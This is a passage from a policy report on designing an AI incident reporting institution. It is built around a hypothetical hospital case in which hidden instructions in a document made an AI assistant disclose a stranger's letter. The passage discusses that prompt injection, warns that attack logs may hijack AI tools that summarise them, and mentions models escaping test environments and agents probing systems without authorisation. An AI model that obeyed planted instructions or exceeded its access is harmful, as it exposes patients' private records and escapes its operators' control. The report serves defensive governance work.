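- record prompts, tool calls and permissions, and keep them for an agreed period;
- put a hold on the relevant records within hours of a report;
- tell the hospital and the institution about an incident at the same time;
- obtain the same promises from the developer.

The last promise is necessary because the hospital cannot enforce a contract it has not signed. Telling everyone at once matters because delays add up. If each contract along the chain allows 72 hours and each company uses all of it, news from the developer takes six days to reach the hospital.

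The contract should also state that no confidentiality clause prevents a report to the institution. Otherwise the software firm could be sued for telling the coordinator that the developer's model leaks letters. Audit rights are of limited use because few hospitals employ anyone who can interpret a model's logs, so the hospital should be able to send the institution's staff in its place.

A small software firm will struggle to get any of this from a large developer, which typically offers every customer the same terms. The institution could make standard clauses a condition of membership. A developer would then accept them once and the firm wouldn't have to negotiate, but this works only for developers that want to be members.

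### The SAFE draft

In August 2026, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed rules for much of this as part of a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and asked for comments. Nvidia announced the alliance in July, and the Linux Foundation now runs it. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They used NASA's confidential aviation reporting system as a model.

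The draft invites AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses.

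They would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials, the identities involved and traces of what the agent did. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison fits the hospital case, where the harness belongs to the software firm and the model's developer may never see what it records. The firm should record which password or key the assistant used and then cancel it, because an archive of working keys would be a target for theft.

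We can apply the draft's deadlines to the hospital's case by counting from October 13, when the hospital learned of the letter. The 72-hour period comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the other periods from Axios.

| Step | Time allowed | Date in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | October 13 |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | October 16 |
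| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | October 19 |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | November 12 |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days | January 11, 2027 |

The confidential report would be due the day before the software firm found the hidden instructions, so the firm could report little more than that a patient saw the wrong letter. That is acceptable in a first notice if the firm has to add to it later. The timing of the public report is a bigger problem, because it would be due a month before the coordinator's notice of December 14, while Developer B was still working on its update. SAFE makes this report subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, which would allow the firm to wait. But the same wording would also let a company wait because publication was embarrassing. SAFE should require a company that misses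 the 30-day deadline to give the exchange a reason and a new date.

The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A belief that the target was only a simulation may explain the event, but the member must still report it. The rule is sensible because other organisations need to protect themselves whatever anyone believed, and arguing about intent could take months. In the hospital's case, nobody at the software firm meant to show anyone a stranger's letter, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the model to have intended it. Intent can still matter later, when a regulator decides on a penalty.

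Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects near misses to be SAFE's most valuable material. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he points out that nobody publishes cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. At another clinic, for example, the assistant might have read the same document and tried to open a letter that its settings blocked. No patient would have noticed, but the log would have shown that the attack was spreading.

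SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. The alliance has more than 100 member companies, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not among them. OpenAI and Anthropic make the models that escaped from test environments before SAFE was proposed. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but the companies he was describing may well be the ones most willing to share information.

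### Objections to sharing, and how far they go

Someone who reads the log of an attack can learn how to repeat it, so the coordinator sends the exact wording only to developers and approved testers. Recipients should also handle the log as an attack that could still work. If an analyst pastes it into an AI tool and asks for a summary, that tool may also follow the attacker's instructions.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, such as the standing instructions a software firm gives its assistant or a developer's methods for filtering dangerous requests. Investigators looking into one letter rarely need the model's weights or training data. When they do need something sensitive, a reviewer can inspect it on the company's premises and report only the finding, but outsiders then have to trust a finding they cannot check.

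The letter's contents have nothing to do with why the assistant opened it, so the firm can reproduce the failure with invented patients, and the coordinator can work from a session identifier. The hospital still needs a lawful reason to pass on any personal data that remains, and the law on medical records differs between countries.

Litigation is a more serious problem, since the person whose letter leaked could sue, and their lawyer could ask the court for everything the firm preserved. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a commercial blog post, argues that companies will therefore hold back. It contrasts SAFE, which has no safe harbour, with aviation, where NASA holds the reports and removes identities, and the regulator waives penalties. But that waiver doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing a pilot, so a similar one would not protect the firm from the lawsuit or the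 lawyer's request for its records.

It would be better to treat the logs and the analysis differently. Logs are evidence of what happened, and the injured patient should be able to get them through a court. The law could protect an engineer's frank note to the institution about what the firm should have done, because the engineer might not otherwise write it. A court may also punish a firm that deletes logs after an incident to avoid a lawsuit. This division would not satisfy a company whose logs are damning, but keeping those logs secret would make the patient lose their case.

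Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making private agreements, so lawyers for rival AI developers may worry about the developers sharing information. The risk is manageable if they share technical facts and leave out prices, customers and launch plans. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreeing on a response is riskier, so each developer should decide independently how to respond. For example, developers can all learn that hidden instructions work on their models, but if they agreed not to sell document-reading assistants until spring, they would be restricting what customers can buy.

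### What the 2015 Act protects and when it expires

American companies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for some of these protections. The Act, known as CISA 2015 but separate from the agency CISA, covers the voluntary sharing of cyber threat indicators (roughly, the facts needed to recognise an attack or a weakness) and defensive measures. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption, protection for communications between lawyers and clients, confidential treatment of business information given to the government, and precedence over state law. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act also exempts shared information from freedom of information requests and limits liability for sharing.

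In the hospital's case, the Act would probably cover a description of the hidden instructions and advice on blocking them. The sender would have to remove personal details known to be unrelated to the threat. The person whose letter leaked could still sue over the leak, because the Act only protects the sender from liability for sharing the information. The Act would not clearly cover a report that the assistant had recommended the wrong dose of a medicine when no attacker was involved. Safety reports would therefore need separate legal protection, as would reports sent under another country's law.

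The Act is also temporary. It expired on September 30, 2025, came back into force on November 12, and lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, before Congress renewed it through September 30 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Congress then extended it again in a temporary funding law, which *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes as postponing the longer debate. The protections now run until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

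A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House-passed version would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that section. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). House and Senate negotiators were still working on the bill later in November, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

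The institution should decide in advance what its members will do if the Act lapses again. They could continue to send protective advice, which carries little legal risk, and pass technical details only to the coordinator. Members can agree by contract to keep information secret or not to sue each other, but a contract cannot exempt them from antitrust law, so competitors might have to pause direct exchanges until their lawyers had reviewed them.

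### Sharing among frontier developers

Developers of the most advanced models have reasons to exchange information that never becomes an incident report. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body. SAFE would fall between the two, because its reports go to an industry exchange but have deadlines.

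The slides also cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Such a group can quickly send detailed technical warnings to the companies most likely to have the same problem. But neither the hospital nor its software supplier would belong to it, and if a warning had stayed among developers, the firm would not have been told to restrict access to letters. The institution would need an agreement with the forum to pass on any information deployers can act on.

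Rivals may also share less than they promise. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford was asked in October whether members of the Open Secure AI Alliance would share information with competitors. He acknowledged that market pressures would lead some companies to ask whether sharing was best for them, Tech.eu reported. They might fear that competitors would use the information to win customers. In the coordinator's October results, for example, B's model disclosed letters least often of the three affected models, and B's sales staff could use that in their pitches. The coordinator should therefore give each developer only its own result until publication.

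The institution could encourage companies to contribute by giving more information to those that do. This would discourage a developer from collecting everyone else's warnings while hiding its own failures. But if the rule applied to everyone, it would punish a clinic that had nothing to report. The institution should give protective advice to every deployer that needs it, and could reserve detailed test material for developers that supply some themselves.

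### Access tiers in the hospital's case

The table below applies these choices. "Trusted members" are approved testers and security staff at other companies who have signed the institution's confidentiality rules. The dates follow the coordinator's hypothetical schedule.

| Item | Affected parties | Coordinator | Trusted members | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | The hospital and the person it was addressed to | No | No | Only a regulator with a legal right to it | No |
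| Patients' names | The hospital | Only if the patient gives a name | No | Only a regulator with a legal right to them | No |
| The patient's account | The hospital and software firm | Yes | Summary | Summary | Summary from December 14 |
| Session log and tool calls | The software firm; the developer sees its own part | Yes, with names replaced | No | On a legal request | No |
| Permissions on October 13 | The hospital and software firm | Yes | General description | General description | General description from December 14 |
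| Exact hidden instructions | The software firm and Developers A, B and C | Yes, in separate storage | Approved testers only | Agencies that test models | No, with a review in March |
| Affected models and versions | Each developer and its known customers | Yes | Testers from October 22, others from December 14 | Yes | From December 14 |
| Test results | Each developer sees its own | All | From December 14 | All | From December 14 |
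| Protective advice | As soon as it is ready | Yes | From November 6 | From November 6 | From December 14, or earlier if attacks begin |
| The hospital's name | The hospital and software firm | Yes | No | When the law requires it | Only if the hospital agrees |

The coordinator sees nearly everything about the attack but has no reason to read the letter. The government column also includes less than some officials would like. A security agency can use knowledge of a weakness to defend hospitals, but it may also want to keep the weakness secret for its own intelligence work, and a regulator might use a voluntary report as the basis for a fine. The institution should give agencies what they need to protect people and release the rest only in response to requests made under a specific law.

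The risk of a leak also grows with the number of trusted members. Suppose each organisation that receives the exact instructions has a 1% chance of leaking them during the embargo, independently of the others. With 12 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. With 120, roughly the size of the alliance behind SAFE, it is about 70%. Giving access to everyone who signs a form would, before long, have much the same effect as publishing the instructions, so the coordinator should approve people for particular items and record who opens them.

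### Removing identities, combining cases and delaying release

Staff can remove details that identify people before information reaches a wider tier, but deleting names is seldom enough. If only one hospital in a town uses the assistant, a description that includes the town and the date identifies the hospital, and colleagues may then recognise the patient. The institution could require every published description to fit at least five hospitals, which would mean giving the country and month rather than the town and exact date.

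Staff also need a way to notice that two reports concern the same patient. Replacing the patient's number with a random code is safer than replacing it with a hash, provided that the hospital keeps the list matching codes to patients. Although nobody can calculate the number from its hash, a ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and compare the results.

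Removing details from a report can also hide the cause of the incident. If the two patients had the same surname, the cause might have been a mix-up in the records rather than hidden instructions, and an investigator who saw only "Patient 1" and "Patient 2" would miss that possibility. The hospital can add a note on whether the names, birth dates or appointment times matched. Hiding the supplier's name protects the firm's reputation, but a clinic that reads the warning cannot tell whether it uses the same product.

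Combining cases into counts hides the individuals involved. The institution might publish the number of letters disclosed each quarter, by supplier, and leave out any count below five. Suppose it reports 12 in all, with 6 for one supplier, 5 for another and a blank for the third. Anyone can subtract and find that the third had one. To prevent this, the institution would have to hide a second count or leave out the total. Combined counts are useful for spotting trends, but they lack the detail a clinic needs to repair its assistant, and the first case of a new attack won't appear in the table because it is only one case.

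Delaying publication preserves the full details and gives companies time to act, but it leaves people who don't know about the problem at risk. Suppose 200 clinics use vulnerable assistants and each has a 2% chance of disclosing a letter in any month. A three-month delay would allow about 12 more disclosures. If effective private advice reached 150 of the clinics at the start, there would be about three. The institution should therefore send the advice first, withhold only the attack details, and set a date on which somebody must decide whether to release them.

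## Deciding who runs the institution and what powers it has

Someone has to decide when to release the details of an attack, and a company that dislikes the decision will question their right to make it. Suppose the coordinator repeats its tests on March 15, 2027, and Developer C's model still discloses strangers' letters in 85 of 400 runs. C has never answered a message, and the persuasion and publicity that worked on Developers A and B have not worked on C. The power to impose fines might get C to respond, but A and B may have cooperated partly because the coordinator could not fine them.

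### Learning from failures or holding companies to account

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven decisions. The choice of policy goal affects most of the others. The two right-hand columns below are a rough guide to what suits each goal, but real systems vary.

| Decision | Options | To learn from failures | To hold companies to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Prevent the next failure | Correct or penalise the last one |
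| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Employees and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies and victims, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Whatever others can learn from | Whatever the law covers |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four, especially near misses | Mostly serious harm |
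| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Usually voluntary | Usually compulsory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential or anonymous | Companies named to the regulator; outsiders may stay anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warnings and analysis | Audits, orders and fines |

Wei and Heim looked at American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single system can in theory both learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, but few do, because the two goals often call for opposite design choices. For example, a company will hesitate to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may require two separate systems. They chose their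 examples deliberately, so their claim that combined systems are rare is a judgement rather than a measured rate.

Some simple arithmetic shows where the conflict is worst. Imagine a company that thinks only about penalties. If it reports an event, it pays a fine *F* with probability *q*. If it stays silent, the authority finds out anyway with probability *d*, and the company then pays *F* plus an extra penalty *P* for hiding the event. The company reports when

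*qF* < *d*(*F* + *P*)

Suppose the fine for an event is $200,000, one report in ten leads to a fine, and a company caught hiding an event pays the fine plus a $1 million penalty. Reporting then costs the company $20,000 on average. If the event was a near miss that nobody outside noticed, the chance of discovery might be 1%, so silence costs $12,000 on average and the company says nothing. If a patient died, the chance of discovery might be 60%, so silence would cost $720,000 on average and the company should report even if a fine is certain.

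If the authority relied only on penalties to get the near miss reported, it would have to raise the penalty for hiding it above $1.8 million, which is far out of proportion for an event that hurt nobody. It could instead waive the $200,000 fine for companies that come forward. Real companies also consider lawsuits, reputation and conscience, but the example is another reason to pair a compulsory channel for serious harm with a protected voluntary one, though it doesn't settle whether one organisation can run both.

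### Four possible hosts

The institution could belong to a regulator, a non-regulatory government agency, an independent non-profit or a consortium of companies.

| | Regulator | Non-regulatory agency | Independent non-profit | Industry consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Victims may trust it; companies fear penalties | Companies risk less by reporting | Depends on its record and its funders | High among members, lower among victims |
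| Reach | Every company the law covers | Anyone willing to report | Anyone willing to report | Mainly members |
| Funding | Taxes, or fees set by law | Taxes | Grants, donations and contracts | Membership fees |
| Independence | From industry in law; less so from politicians | Somewhat more from politicians | From both, if no funder dominates | From government, but not from members |
| Risk of capture | It may come to depend on companies' cooperation | It needs companies' expertise and reports | A large funder may steer it | Members write the rules |
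| Example | The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch | NASA's aviation reporting system | AI Incident Database | The SAFE draft |

Wei and Heim cite evidence that product safety improves when the public can report to regulators, especially if the regulators act on the reports. But a regulator may avoid asking for reports because a large number of them could make its supervision look poor. Agencies that do not regulate have less reason to avoid asking.

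A government agency that hosts the institution should expect few reports directly from patients. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, only 10% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to a government agency, so most reports from users will still come through hospitals and other deployers.

Non-profit organisations can collect reports without anyone's permission, but their AI incident databases still lack support from industry and government. Wei and Heim cite the National Performance on Dams Program as an example of a database supported by both. It combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. State, federal and industry engineers wrote its guidelines for reporting incidents.

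A consortium has people who understand the systems, and it can begin as soon as its members agree. But Developer C never joined one, and a patient has little reason to trust one that includes the firm that leaked the letter.

### The proposed hub at NIST and the missing AI centre

The most detailed American proposal for a non-regulatory host comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST. Companies, researchers and the public could report to it, and could choose to reveal their names only to its staff. Employees who reported credible threats would be protected from retaliation. Contributors would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports, but would lose that advantage if they opted out of having their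 own data shared.

Croxton and colleagues prefer NIST as the hub's host because it works with companies on standards and does not enforce rules against them. They considered CISA but doubted that it had the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological threats. They also cite NIST's experience with the National Vulnerability Database, but the database had already fallen behind by the time they published. NIST may therefore lack the staff to run the hub, even if it is trustworthy enough to host it.

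The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. That estimate is shaky because Croxton and colleagues say the upper bound comes from the 2024 funding of a compulsory cyber reporting programme, which they give as $73.9 million. Under their proposal, the hub's staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimise retribution against organisations that reported voluntarily. A company's lawyer would want to know exactly what those steps were before advising the company to report.

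The AI information-sharing centre proposed in the 2025 AI Action Plan would be something between a government agency and a consortium. Homeland Security would set it up with the White House's cyber director and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen could report only an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre had apparently not opened by early July, when the newest story on CyberScoop's page about it was still from the day Andersen spoke.

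### Who pays

Whoever funds the institution has some power over it. Congress can cut an agency's budget, and the vulnerability database's troubles began when a single contract lapsed. Croxton and colleagues note that the existing incident databases depend on continued support from the organisations behind them.

Membership fees create a different problem because they can discourage a consortium from criticizing its largest members. Suppose a consortium costs $20 million a year and its five largest members each pay $2.4 million. A harsh notice about any one of them could cost the consortium 12% of its income. Equal fees would avoid this, but with 100 members, each would pay $200,000, which few clinics could afford.

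A charge on large developers, set by law and collected whether or not they like the institution's findings, would be safer than either. The law could fix it for five years at a time. Companies would still have some influence because the institution needs their engineers, and that influence is harder to remove. Wei and Heim note that copying the aviation regulator's close relationship with industry, which helped its voluntary programmes, could raise concerns about regulatory capture in AI. The institution could at least bar its staff from handling cases about a recent employer and disclose its meetings with developers.

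### Why NASA runs aviation's system, and why the railways stayed away

Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, gave the job of running the system to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identities from the reports, and the FAA cannot use the reports to take action against anyone, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

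The Federal Railroad Administration copied the system and also got NASA to run it. Its Confidential Close Call Reporting System began as a pilot in 2007. Only 23 of nearly 800 American railroads were taking part in August 2022, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). FreightWaves reports that these were nine passenger railroads, one mid-sized railroad (Class II) and 13 small ones (Class III), so none belonged to the largest class of freight railroads.

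Some railroads that stayed out doubted that reports would remain confidential and said they already had similar systems, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2022). Wei and Heim recount that others joined but left because they thought the system was ineffective. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the regulator share the system's findings with the rest of the industry, which might persuade more railroads to join. Jefferies (2023), writing for the Association of American Railroads, agreed that useful findings should reach the wider industry promptly.

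There may also be a structural reason. Pilots mainly worry about action by the FAA, which could promise by itself not to use the reports. Because railway workers mainly worry about discipline by their employer, their protection depends on the employer agreeing to take part. That gives a company a veto over whether its employees can report safely. This explanation is an inference from how the two systems work and does not come from the GAO, but it fits the pattern of participation.

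After a train derailed in Ohio in 2023 and released toxic gases, the large freight railroads said they would join. Two and a half years later, PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that none of them had, although BNSF and Norfolk Southern had begun trials. By February 2024, Congress was considering proposals that included requiring every railroad to take part (Goldman, 2024, *Freight Rail Safety Legislation in the 118th Congress*).

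NASA ran both systems, so choosing a trusted host is not enough. An AI institution should let an engineer at the software firm report even if the firm hasn't joined, and should send members useful warnings within its first months. Wei and Heim see further obstacles in AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data, failures affect many industries at once, and there are almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

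### Investigating and routing without a regulator's powers

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States but cannot regulate anyone. It can recommend a change to an aircraft but not order one. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to its insulation from politics and partly to its inclusion of outside experts and the affected parties in its investigations. Companies have a reason to help because they get access to information about the accident by taking part.

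This incentive could work in the hospital's case. Developer A cannot see what the software firm's harness recorded, and the firm cannot see how the model behaves for other customers, so each would learn something by joining an investigation. But a party to an investigation may try to influence the findings, so companies should supply facts and comment on drafts while the institution's staff write the conclusions.

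The US Coast Guard runs the National Response Center as a single point of contact for many kinds of incident. The center's staff pass each report to the agency responsible, so callers do not have to know which agency deals with what. Reports of ecological damage go to the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, and reports of railway accidents go to the Federal Railroad Administration.

A service that routes reports to the right agency would be very helpful to a patient whose letter could concern a privacy authority, a health regulator and a cybersecurity agency. But routing works only if some agency can take the report. If an AI assistant gives bad diet advice and no agency supervises such assistants, the institution would have to keep the case itself. It should also remain responsible for every report it passes on until the recipient accepts the case in writing.

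### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 and modeled it on the transportation board (Rosenzweig 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). It had operated for less than three years when the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, in a memo dated January 20, 2025, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The department said it was "eliminating the misuse of resources" (TechTarget). At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telephone companies.

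In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one of the dismissed members said the board had needed a few years to settle how it investigates. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board earlier, expected new members to have to start from scratch. The seats were still empty in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic and a classified government network within days of one another. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that Microsoft wrote its own account of what went wrong, while the FAA was investigating alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at a site linked to the trouble. Officials had not connected any of the outages to hackers.

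Creating the next board by statute would help, but it may not be enough. In the same week, the administration disbanded a school safety board that Congress had written into law, and *Trump Admin. Axes Newly Created School Safety Board* (Blad, 2025) described the board's fate as unclear. An AI institution should therefore have further protections, such as overlapping fixed terms for members and an agreement that a second organisation keeps a copy of the records and can finish open cases.

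Two bills would create successors. One, introduced by Senator Ed Markey in September 2026, would set up an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

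The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on November 18, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Its members would decide by majority vote what to investigate, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). Neither this board nor Markey's could regulate or would be likely to investigate one misdirected letter. Markey's could, however, examine weaknesses across a whole category of technology, which might include models that obey instructions in documents.

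### Five powers and what they are for

Most of the institution's work needs less power than people might expect. The table lists five powers and what each would achieve against Developer C.

| Power | What needs it | Can a contract supply it? | Effect on Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports | A complete catalogue of serious incidents | Yes, for members | C must report incidents it knows about |
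| Demand evidence | Verification and investigation | Yes, for members | C must say who uses its model |
| Publish without consent | Warning other deployers | Not needed for facts the institution found itself | Customers learn that C has not acted |
| Order a correction | None of the four functions | Partly, through expulsion | C must repair or restrict the model |
| Fine | Enforcing the other powers | Only as an agreed penalty for members | Ignoring the institution becomes expensive |

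**Requiring reports.** The coordinator did not need a legal duty to pass on the patient's report, but the catalogue's figures for serious incidents won't mean much unless reporting them is legally required. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). When the group met on November 12, members were still discussing standards and no rule had been adopted (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). An announced requirement is weak if nobody has said what happens to developers that don't report.

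**Demanding evidence.** The coordinator can test C's model without C's help because another service hosts it. But it doesn't have C's list of customers, and those hospitals and firms can protect patients even if C does nothing. A power to demand evidence would be most valuable for getting this list. Wei and Heim warn that firms which fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, so the power should come with a duty to keep certain logs. It should not cover the frank analysis that people volunteer. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from use in court.

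Any of the four hosts could publish a notice without the company's consent, and doing so costs little. The main dangers are error and a defamation suit, so the institution should show the company the evidence first, and a law could protect accurate notices made in good faith. Settlements are another obstacle, and Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public. If the person whose letter leaked sued the software firm, the firm might offer money in return for silence. The law should prevent firms from enforcing such a clause against someone who reports to the institution.

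**Ordering a correction.** An order to "fix" C's model would be hard to obey, because perhaps no developer knows how to stop a model from ever following hidden instructions. A regulator could instead bar C from supplying the model for products that open personal records until the model passes an agreed test. C should be able to appeal, because this is a serious restriction. The institution should avoid ordering a particular repair and then verifying it, because its staff would have an interest in finding that the repair had worked.

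**Fining.** Fines are useful only for making companies comply with the institution's other powers. They also damage voluntary reporting more than any other power does, as in the near-miss example. A court or a separate regulator can impose them after the institution has published its findings, provided it must prove the case with evidence it obtained itself and not from a confidential report.

### Extending an existing body or founding a new one

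The main argument for using existing cyber bodies is that a new one would take time to set up. CERT/CC already has a working platform and relationships with suppliers, while the Cyber Safety Review Board needed years to settle its methods. CISA (2025) has a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which covers international partners and explains what the agency does with reports. A new body would also add to the confusion over reporting requirements. Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates, across 22 federal agencies.

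IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes this argument against the proposed AI centre. IT-ISAC is an existing centre, so it could lose members and attention to a new one. Its argument is fairly strong for attacks on AI systems, which its members already deal with, but weaker for safety failures that involve no attacker.

The existing bodies are also less stable than they look. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the council where companies and officials discussed threats to critical infrastructure, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the department has since set up a replacement, but without the liability protections that companies had relied on. Hospitals that spoke frankly in the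 old council might therefore withhold information from the new one.

CISA's position is uncertain. Rosenzweig notes that it has had no permanent leader since January 2025. It has also been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) say the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August proposal that would expand CISA's role by making it the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres.

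A new body's mandate would cover safety and rights from the start, and it could hire doctors and lawyers as well as security analysts. But it would open with no contacts, no track record and perhaps no reports. It would probably be better to create a small office for the work that nobody does now, mainly safety reports, the shared records and verification, and to pay CERT/CC to keep handling security disclosures. Security reports could then still go to CERT/CC if the new office failed.

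### One body or many, and cases that cross borders

A central body can notice that two clinics in different regions have the same problem. It also gives patients one place to report and companies one form to fill in. However, a single government decision can close it, as happened to the review board, and its staff cannot know every hospital, bank and school.

Wei and Heim describe how pesticide reporting combines local knowledge with national oversight. Systems at five levels pass information upward, and each filters out what matters only locally. National and international systems generally focus on severe incidents, incidents that may predict worse ones, and lessons that apply to a whole industry.

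Filtering reports at regional offices can hide widespread problems from the upper levels. Suppose ten offices each see two letters disclosed by the same trick, and each forwards only problems it has seen five times. Nobody learns that there were 20 such letters. Each office should therefore send up a short coded record of every case, giving the product, the model and the technique, and keep the patient's account and other details locally.

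The same arrangement suits cases that cross borders. Suppose Developer C is in a different country from the hospital. The institution in the hospital's country has the evidence but may have little power over C, whereas the authorities in C's country can visit C's office. The institution in the hospital's country would lead on the incident and on protecting local patients. The one in C's country would lead on getting the model repaired, using the test results and the hidden instructions but no information about the patient.

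Countries share reports of civil aviation and nuclear power incidents through international organisations. To join the International Atomic Energy Agency's incident reporting system, a country must generally have a national system first, so that somebody has already checked and filtered the reports it sends. An international network for AI incidents could set the same condition, but some developers will be in countries without a national institution, and the hospital's coordinator would still have to contact them directly.

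A government that receives a working attack on hospital AI assistants so that it can warn its own hospitals could also use the attack against another country's hospitals. Members of the network should therefore share protective advice freely, but send exact attack instructions only to institutions that have agreed to the same rules on storage and access. An institution legally required to hand everything to an intelligence agency cannot honestly agree to those rules, so it should receive only the advice.

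### Two workable allocations of authority

Either arrangement below could work. Both keep confidential reports away from whoever imposes fines, but they give the institution very different powers.

| Task | Separate learning body | Public authority with a protected channel |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A non-profit, or an agency that does not regulate | A new statutory authority |
| Voluntary reports | The learning body | An outside operator, as NASA is for the FAA |
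| Compulsory reports | Existing regulators | The authority |
| Coordination and records | The learning body | The authority, with CERT/CC for security flaws |
| Evidence for verification | Members supply it under contract | The authority can demand it |
| Publication without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Orders to correct | Existing regulators | The authority, through a unit that does not verify repairs |
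| Fines | Existing regulators | A court, at the authority's request |
| Funding | Grants, with a limit on any one funder | A charge on large developers, set by law |

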